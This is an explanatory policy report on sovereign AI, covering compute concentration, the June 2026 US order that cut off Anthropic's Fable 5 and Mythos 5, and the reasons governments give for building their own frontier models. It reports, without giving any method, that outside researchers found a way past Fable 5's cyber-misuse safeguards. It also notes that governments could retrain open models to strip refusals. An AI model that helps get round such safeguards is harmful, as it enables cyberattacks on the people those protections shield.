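# Why states build their own frontier AI, and what a fragmented field means for safety

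## Who builds frontier AI and what governments mean by autonomy

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state controls to a degree it chooses, from where its data is stored to whether it trains its own models. Governments have taken up the idea because a handful of companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and other countries depend on what those companies choose to offer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that tracks government-backed sovereign AI projects, counted 184 in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026).

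Most of these projects are modest. But if some governments build systems as powerful as the best American and Chinese ones, more organisations will have to prevent misuse of very capable AI and keep it from acting in ways nobody intended.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights.

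Developers find the weights by training. They give the model huge amounts of text to predict, measure each prediction's error, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Later rounds reward the model for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When the finished model runs, a process called inference, chips use the weights to compute an answer to a question without changing them.

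Training and running a model both need compute, meaning time on specialised chips. Training takes a large block of compute for weeks or months. Running the model takes a little for each request, which adds up when there are many users. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and about half to serve around a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, bases such estimates on company filings, power capacity and data on individual data centres.

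Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run and modify it. Most leading companies therefore keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send in requests, and they can end that access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall copies already downloaded, but they can decline to publish the next version.

Open weights give a user less than open-source software does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that information, a government can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it.

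Distillation lets a developer use a stronger model to improve its own without having the stronger model's weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

### The developers at the frontier

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself and keeps up as the frontier moves. Keeping up is the hard part, because a model that led the field a year ago no longer does. Epoch AI tracks five leading developers, all American-owned, and estimates how much compute each was using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip.

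| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals overlap too much to settle the order at the top. The figures are also a year old, which matters because OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. They still give a sense of what it takes to be in the group.

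China's developers are harder to place because the same estimates leave them out. Moonshot has the clearest claim to being at the frontier, based on its models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also build large models and publish weights for many of them. Nobody outside the United States and China is at the frontier yet. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, places only those two countries at frontier scale in training and lists Britain, France, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates as emerging.

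If a country has no frontier developer, how close it can get to the frontier depends a good deal on how far the best open-weight models trail. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the open-weight lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

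Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of cybersecurity skill that closed models reached six to seven months earlier. An older comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. That difference suggests that some open models do better on questions their developers could see in advance. All of these comparisons use publicly released models, so they miss any that the leading companies have built but not released. Three or four months is a fair estimate of the lag in general ability, as far as the public can measure it, but it is probably too short for the skills a defence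 ministry would care about most.

### Where the compute is

The United States and China are often said to have 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index behind the project count, includes this figure, which comes from Epoch AI data. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the dataset behind those shares. It covers only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, so the 90 per cent figure is rough.

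Newer estimates, based on customs records, are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in October 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute that reached users since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China, for a combined share of a little over four-fifths. The drop from 90 per cent probably reflects the change of method more than a wider spread of chips, since the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, citing the same data). China has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

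Chips located in one country may also belong to companies from another. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from the big cloud companies. A government that wants to train a large model has to rent from the same few companies or buy its own chips from suppliers that are mostly American.

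### Sovereign AI as a matter of degree

Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to act on its own decisions without needing another state's permission or supplies. Sovereign AI is one means to it, and experts do not take it to mean doing everything at home. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a "spectrum of strategies" that strengthen a country's capacity to make independent decisions about the AI it deploys and uses. Chatham House, a London institute, uses "middle powers" to mean countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence how it develops. Its paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats sovereign AI as a country's ability to "influence, develop and deploy" the technology in line with national interests.

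Some countries would rate differently under the two definitions. A state that buys all its AI abroad, but from several suppliers it can switch between, rates well under the Brookings definition, which is based on freedom to decide. It rates less well under Chatham House's because it develops no AI itself.

They agree in rejecting full self-sufficiency. The supply chain has too many points that a single country or firm controls. American companies design the leading chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Netherlands and Japan supply the manufacturing machines. Tanner and colleagues call complete independence infeasible for "almost any country", and Chatham House rules it out even for the two superpowers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supply much of the AI that governments depend on and also donate to Brookings, which may matter when judging advice to manage dependence rather than escape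 it. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings, and the facts about chip supply do not depend on its account.

A state can stop at any of several points on the way to autonomy. Each point costs more to reach than the one before and removes a different dependence.

1. Control of data. The state decides who holds its data and on what terms others may train on it. India runs AIKosha, a national platform for sharing datasets.

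2. Hosting on national soil. The data centre is inside the country, under its laws, though a foreign company may own the technology and operate it. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, a $3.54 billion project, has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and runs on the American company Oracle's cloud service.

3. Running a model oneself. The state holds a copy of the weights and needs no outside company to answer its requests. Pure cases are hard to find among national projects, because governments that download a model usually go on to alter it. Switzerland comes close. The canton of Ticino took Apertus, a Swiss model with public weights, and tuned it to translate confidential documents, a job for which few officials would want to send text to a foreign server. At that task it beats a version of Meta's Llama.

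4. Adapting an open-weight model. Engineers continue the training of someone else's model on local material, at a fraction of the cost of starting afresh. Singapore has put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a project for Southeast Asian languages, and CNAS lists Alibaba's Qwen among the foreign models on which Singapore builds.

5. Training a model. The state or its companies start from nothing and so depend on no foreign weights. In South Korea a consortium under SK Telecom trained A.X K1, with 519 billion weights, in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was around a thousand times larger, although that total covers all of OpenAI's work and not a single training run.

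6. Training at the frontier. The United States is the clear example. Britain shows how a country can lose its place here without any foreign government lifting a finger: DeepMind grew up in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, as Chatham House recounts.

Moving up this scale mostly shifts a government's dependence from one foreign supplier to another. A government that replaces a foreign cloud company with a national data centre then depends on a foreign chipmaker, and Nvidia alone supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The step from training a model to training one at the frontier is also far larger than the others. Every national model in the index that was trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights.

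Governments often promise more than the think tanks recommend. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) observe that strategies in South Korea, Britain and the European Union generally call for building every layer of AI at home and treat any reliance on others as a weakness to eliminate. The projects governments fund look more like managed dependence. More than three-fifths of those CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one. The ambition should still be taken seriously. Another Brookings report warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could narrow a country's choices in defence, industry and politics while its formal sovereignty appears intact, and a government that believes this has a reason to keep trying to build more of its own AI.

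Governments fear a cut-off, the loss of access to a foreign AI system through a decision of its supplier or the supplier's government, and one in June 2026 showed that the fear has a basis. They respond with national programmes. If some of these produce new frontier developers, the result is fragmented development, in which frontier AI is in the hands of many developers under separate governments that share few rules and little information. The safety concern is that competition and poor coordination could then make all the developers less careful. Any of these steps might not happen. A government may decide that open weights and a second supplier are protection enough. It may put its money into data centres, as in 80 per cent of the new projects in the first half of 2026, and never into a frontier model. A programme that does aim for the frontier may not get there. Extra developers might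 also make AI safer by checking one another's work.

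## How a foreign government or company can cut off access to AI

In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two of the most capable AI models for more than two weeks because the US government had forbidden their developer, Anthropic, to serve foreigners. The government used an export control, a law that requires a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. It had applied such controls to chips for years, but never to the use of a running model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

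### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government before the launch and received its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

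Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any "foreign person" use either model, anywhere in the world. In export law, that means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered allied governments and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

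Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses that had built the new models into their daily work still stopped in the middle of tasks.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted, as it had been by Anthropic's choice before the order. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government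 to give more American and international partners access, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In September, the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without having to publish a rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau had sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed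 the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The letter cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power to require licences where an export might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

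More basically, it is unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but users of Fable 5 receive only its answers. The bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access.

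The government could reply that answers leak the technology, because a rival can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule does not apply to the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer a controlled release.

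An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later. Courts may eventually decide that the department exceeded its powers, but a ruling at the usual pace would have come too late to keep anyone's service running that June.

### The stated reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a fuller account of the administration's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found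 a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the bypass as narrow and the software flaws it exposed as minor and already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied China very little that it did not already have.

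Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the fix. The public evidence supports Anthropic's assessment of how dangerous this bypass was, but it does not show whether officials had other reasons to worry about a model with such strong hacking skills.

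Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Instead, Lutnick lifted the controls after the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

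European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the incident as a deliberate attack on Europe or any other ally. That seems right, since Americans lost the models too. But if the cause was a quarrel between an American company and its own government, staying on good terms with Washington offers allies limited protection, because a similar quarrel could break out whenever someone finds a way past a new model's safeguards.

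### Other ways to lose access

**Chip export controls** limit how much AI a country can run or train in the future. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. It would have given eighteen close allies preferential access to American chips, allowed countries under arms embargoes almost none, and capped the supply to everyone else. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

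The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the repeal formal in November 2026 and added new controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. They don't need one for chips going to American-owned companies there if they report the sales. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore import chips more easily than a Singaporean one.

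The rule also covers data centres in any country that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, about half as many chips as SK Telecom's consortium used to train its model in South Korea. The bureau also deleted the control category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Foreign customers therefore have no published rule on models to plan around, but the government can still send another letter like the one in June.

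**Sanctions on individuals and institutions.** Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, is under American sanctions. Euronews (2026) reported that he booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American company, and lost the reservation within hours. In February 2026, ten other judges and prosecutors at the court were also under sanctions. American companies stopped providing them with goods and services, and some European banks went further than the law required because they feared for their own American business (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

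The losses in these accounts involve travel, shopping and payments, not AI, but an AI subscription from an American company is also a service that sanctions could cut off. On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court and gave it a six-month ultimatum, according to Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The court was already trying to reduce its reliance on American technology.

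A company can refuse service in a region without any government order. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives an example from 2022, when Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection as they approached Russian warships in Crimea because Elon Musk, whose company runs the satellite internet service Starlink, had decided not to activate it there. Ukraine could not compel him to reverse the decision.

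AI companies also limit what customers may do with their models. Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose". In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its models in government work, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

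In this case the customer, not the supplier, ended the relationship, and OpenAI stepped in within hours. A foreign defence ministry in the same dispute would have much less leverage. It could cancel its contract, but it could not put the company on an American blacklist, and it would probably have to replace it with another American company.

Under staged releases, foreign users may get a new model later than Americans do. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can volunteer to give the US government a model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company considered optimal.

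Mythos 5 is the clearer example of nationality affecting who gets access first, since the first approvals after the June shutdown went to American organisations. A month's delay matters little for most purposes, because the best open-weight models are already three or four months behind, but it matters more in cybersecurity. An American power company could be finding and fixing flaws in its systems while a foreign one with the same software waits for the model.

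A foreign government can cut off access to AI by physically attacking data centres. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March, Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets.

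A supplier could also make its service worse without ending it, for example by slowing responses or quietly substituting an older model. Gupta warns that a supplier's home government could arrange this and leave the customer unable to prove it. This is plausible, but Gupta gives no example.

### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn other countries' dependence into power, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Many international networks run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now works similarly, with a handful of products and the cloud services behind them as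 the hub.

The sanctions on the court's judges are the best example of the chokepoint effect. The United States wanted to pressure particular people, and it could do so in Europe because Europeans rely on American payment and travel companies. Chip controls are another example, since American companies design the leading chips.

The June directive is a less clear case of coercion. Washington did close a chokepoint, as Woodward and Rogoyski say, but it was bargaining with Anthropic and asked nothing of the foreign governments whose citizens lost access. The episode showed that the United States could cut off its allies' access, but not that it wanted to coerce them.

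In some of the other cases, no state controlled a hub. Musk made the Starlink decision himself, and Iran was able to damage Amazon's data centres but had no authority over them. The boundary between company and state is sometimes less clear, as in 2026, when the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

Foreign governments also have reason to worry about the panopticon effect. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so it could investigate misuse, and it has since promised to report malicious activity to the government. A foreign ministry that uses such a model sends its questions to a company with legal duties to another state. This does not show that American officials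 have read any ministry's questions. Chinese suppliers present a similar problem, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services.

States that fear being cut off from a technology tend to look for alternatives. The United States long kept the ability to deny others its GPS satellite navigation signal in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison with AI is limited, because a navigation system can remain useful for decades, while a frontier model falls behind within months.

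### What hosting a model at home prevents

A domestic data centre protects against a few problems, such as damage to an undersea cable or an attack on a data centre abroad. It offers much less protection if the company that runs the service, or that company's government, decides to cut off access. Anthropic's licence requirement in June covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so a local server would not have kept Fable 5 available.

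A state is better protected from being cut off if it runs an open-weight model on its own chips, because it doesn't need a supplier to process each request. The table compares this arrangement with an American company running its own closed model in a local data centre.

| Threat | American company runs a closed model locally | State runs an open-weight model on its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw the model | Access ends | The state's copy keeps working |
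| American sanctions on the user | Access ends | The copy keeps working, but American parts and support may stop |
| Supplier's limits on use | The supplier can enforce them by ending service | The supplier has no remote switch |
| Staged release | The newest model may arrive late | The newest model arrives only if its developer publishes the weights |
| Chip export controls | Installed chips keep working, and an American operator may get new ones more easily | Installed chips keep working, but new ones may need a licence |
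| American demand for data | The company may have to hand it over | No American company holds the data |
| Attack on the data centre | Service stops unless there is a backup | Service stops unless there is a backup |

An open-weight model would have kept a government's services running through the June shutdown, though with somewhat less capable AI. That protection weakens over time, because chips fail and need replacing, and the model falls further behind unless somebody publishes a better one. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future models.

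Hosting AI at home can even add to the physical danger. The United Arab Emirates hosts Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud and is one of the two countries where Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres. A government can keep spare copies of a model's weights abroad, but they are of little use in an emergency unless it has also arranged for chips there to run them.

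## Why governments want a frontier model of their own

Governments give half a dozen reasons for wanting more control over AI, and most of them do not require a frontier model. A state can run its hospitals, serve speakers of its own language and keep its secrets within the country with an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. Cyber defence is the main security reason to want the best model. After the cut-off of June 2026, officials tended to make all these arguments together.

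### Official reactions to the cut-off

Two days after Anthropic disabled its models, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that he linked the episode to Canada's wider effort to sell less of its output to the United States.

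The French government reacted most strongly. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France should not depend on the goodwill of partners who could turn off "the access tap". He announced €655 million of new public investment in French AI and said the domestic intelligence agency would stop using software from the American company Palantir, according to The Local's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). The economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the American decision might backfire because it had forced companies everywhere to manage without Anthropic's model, according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*. A day later, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European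 AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

The European Commission was milder, warning that such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reported. At the G7 summit that week, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked for closer cooperation with the United States and for independent bodies to evaluate models before their release. She wanted Europe to have its own AI future, but with trusted partners, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

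The most explicit demands for national models came from politicians outside government. Rennolds (2026) collected several in *'Wake-up call'*. Jordan Bardella, leader of France's far-right National Rally, said that nations without their own models would depend more and more on other powers. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable 5 back and wanted the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models. Ministers in office mostly promised investment and a wider choice of suppliers, although Janas, in *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch*, counts a Commission spokesman among those who think nations must develop and control their own models. France elects a president in 2027, so some of this was campaigning.

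The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, made a more detailed case on 15 June in its note *Dependence Day?* (2026). The note describes the cut-off as the moment the "kill switch" became real. The Council still thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely. It worries more that AI will stop being a cheap commodity and become a scarce resource that a few companies and governments ration.

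The Council wants France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier research, beyond what universities and start-ups now do, and to set aside part of Europe's publicly funded computing power for it. Its reasons include cyber security, control of data, retaining researchers and economic competitiveness. It also describes warnings of catastrophic AI risk as part of a strategy by large technology companies to keep advanced models to themselves. A new European developer that took the same view would have less reason to accept costly precautions against such risks.

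### Military and intelligence use

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said after the cut-off that the most capable models, used in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security, now determine who wins wars (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Lescure told the French parliament that France must depend only on itself in defence.

France's intelligence agency took a more modest step that week when it replaced Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company. Both sell data analysis software, so the change removed an American supplier from a sensitive job but did not give France a new AI model.

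Armed forces also want to be able to modify the AI they use. Gupta compares AI with the Rafale fighter jets that India bought from France. France kept the source code for the radar and the mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. Similarly, a defence ministry that uses a closed AI model cannot retrain it freely, and may not know in advance what the developer has trained it to refuse.

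These are reasons to hold a model's weights, but not necessarily a frontier model's. A small drone has no room for the hardware that a frontier model needs. A ministry with an open-weight model can retrain it on secret material, remove refusals that get in the way and run it on a closed network. The case for a frontier model is stronger in intelligence analysis and military planning, where an opponent may have a better model, though there is little public evidence on how much a lag of a few months would matter there. Chatham House accepts that fully home-grown AI might be best for Britain's national security, but calls it unrealistic on economic and practical grounds.

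### Cyber defence

South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing when the June order put their membership in doubt. In *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*, Shin (2026) called these members a direct casualty of the controls. The French Council calls Europe's reliance on foreign models a "first-order vulnerability" when access to the best cybersecurity models ends.

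Attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws, and an attacker who finds one first can use it before anyone repairs it. Open-weight models trail frontier models by six to seven months at finding flaws, so a defender who relies on them could face attackers with much better tools for half a year at a time.

That is a good argument for access to a frontier model but a weaker one for building one, because borrowed access works just as well while it lasts. Defenders also benefit from each other's work, since Korean users can install an American company's repair to a widely used program. They remain exposed in software that nobody abroad has reason to check, such as the systems that run a national power grid or tax office. A government could use its own model to look for flaws in those systems. It could also look for flaws in other countries' systems, and some governments would want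 the model partly for that.

### Economic dependence

The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to figures Nolan cites from European institutions. On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, von der Leyen presented a package of technology laws with the stated aim of no longer depending on others for the technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running.

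Hospitals and power grids need AI services that stay available, and a somewhat weaker model running on local machines is usually enough for that. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes, for example, would lose little by switching to a slightly older model, provided it had tested the replacement beforehand.

Governments also worry about where the money goes. The French Council expects American AI to become more expensive once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because both have so far subsidised their customers. Open-weight models limit how far prices can rise, since customers can switch to them for many tasks. But to get a share of the profits from selling frontier AI, a country would need a frontier company of its own.

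It is unclear how much a frontier model adds to the wider economy. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that a gap of a few percentage points in capability might not justify the cost of a race, and recommended smaller, more efficient models. The French Council's paper gives competitiveness as a reason to build frontier models, but concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet.

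Many national strategies focus more on using AI than on inventing it. Chatham House notes that Japan hopes AI will make up for a shrinking workforce, and that Vietnam wants to use it in factories and farming. Neither goal requires a domestic frontier developer.

Keeping researchers at home is more demanding. The French Council says that, outside Mistral, AMI Labs and a few others, developers in France have very little chance to work at the frontier. Seven European governments and the Commission cited talent as one reason for launching the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory, on 2 December. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) says the laboratory will work on ideas beyond large language models, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, so it may keep some scientists in Europe without producing a rival to Fable or GPT.

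### Bargaining power

A country is harder to cut off if it can retaliate. In July 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in San Francisco that the country would make itself "irreplaceable" in the supply of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). South Korean companies make most of the world's advanced memory chips, which AI processors need. After the cut-off, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported calls for the country to use its place in the chip trade as leverage, as well as develop a model.

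Some countries can gain influence over American companies and the American government without training a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates used cheap electricity and public money to secure a large data-centre project with OpenAI, according to Chatham House. The Netherlands can bargain with its chipmaking machines.

Having its own model gives a government a different kind of leverage, because a supplier's threat to withdraw service is much weaker when the customer can switch. The replacement only has to be good enough to make losing the service bearable, which for most uses is well short of the frontier. South Korea wants more than a bearable replacement. Its lead strategist called for control of every layer of AI, to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race.

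### Language, culture and prestige

Governments also want AI that works in their languages and reflects their values. Indonesia supports Sahabat-AI, a family of models for its local languages, and Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque. In its AI strategy, Canada promises to protect its culture and languages, and describes alliances as a way to give Canadians more choice in the AI they use (Government of Canada). Authoritarian governments also want to control a model's answers about politics.

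Adapting an open-weight model is usually enough for this purpose. The original developer's choices may survive the adaptation, so a government that distrusts American and Chinese values might want to train a model from scratch. Even then, it would not need to match frontier models in mathematics or programming.

Prestige is harder to document as a motive because ministers seldom admit to it. At a Paris conference in December, French President Emmanuel Macron said of AI that Europeans could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister days before the cut-off, called it the story of "every industry we used to lead". A country can have a useful model without winning a race, so this language suggests that prestige matters too.

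National standing is the only motive that makes being at the frontier a goal in itself. It may not lead many governments to try. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier, while middle powers focus on particular fields such as medicine or robotics.

### When building is worth the price

A government can treat a model of its own as insurance. On the simplest view, it should build if the yearly chance of a cut-off (*p*), multiplied by what the cut-off would cost (*C*), exceeds the yearly cost of building (*B*):

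*p* × *C* > *B*

Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent a year and staying at the frontier costs $125 billion a year, which is one estimate. A cut-off would then have to cost at least $1.25 trillion to justify building, which is about a third of France's annual output or around 6 per cent of the European Union's. For other cases, the break-even point is the annual cost of building divided by the annual chance of a cut-off.

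| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Break-even loss if building costs $1 billion a year | If it costs $10 billion | If it costs $125 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $50 billion | $500 billion | $6.25 trillion |
| 10 per cent | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| 30 per cent | $3.3 billion | $33 billion | $417 billion |

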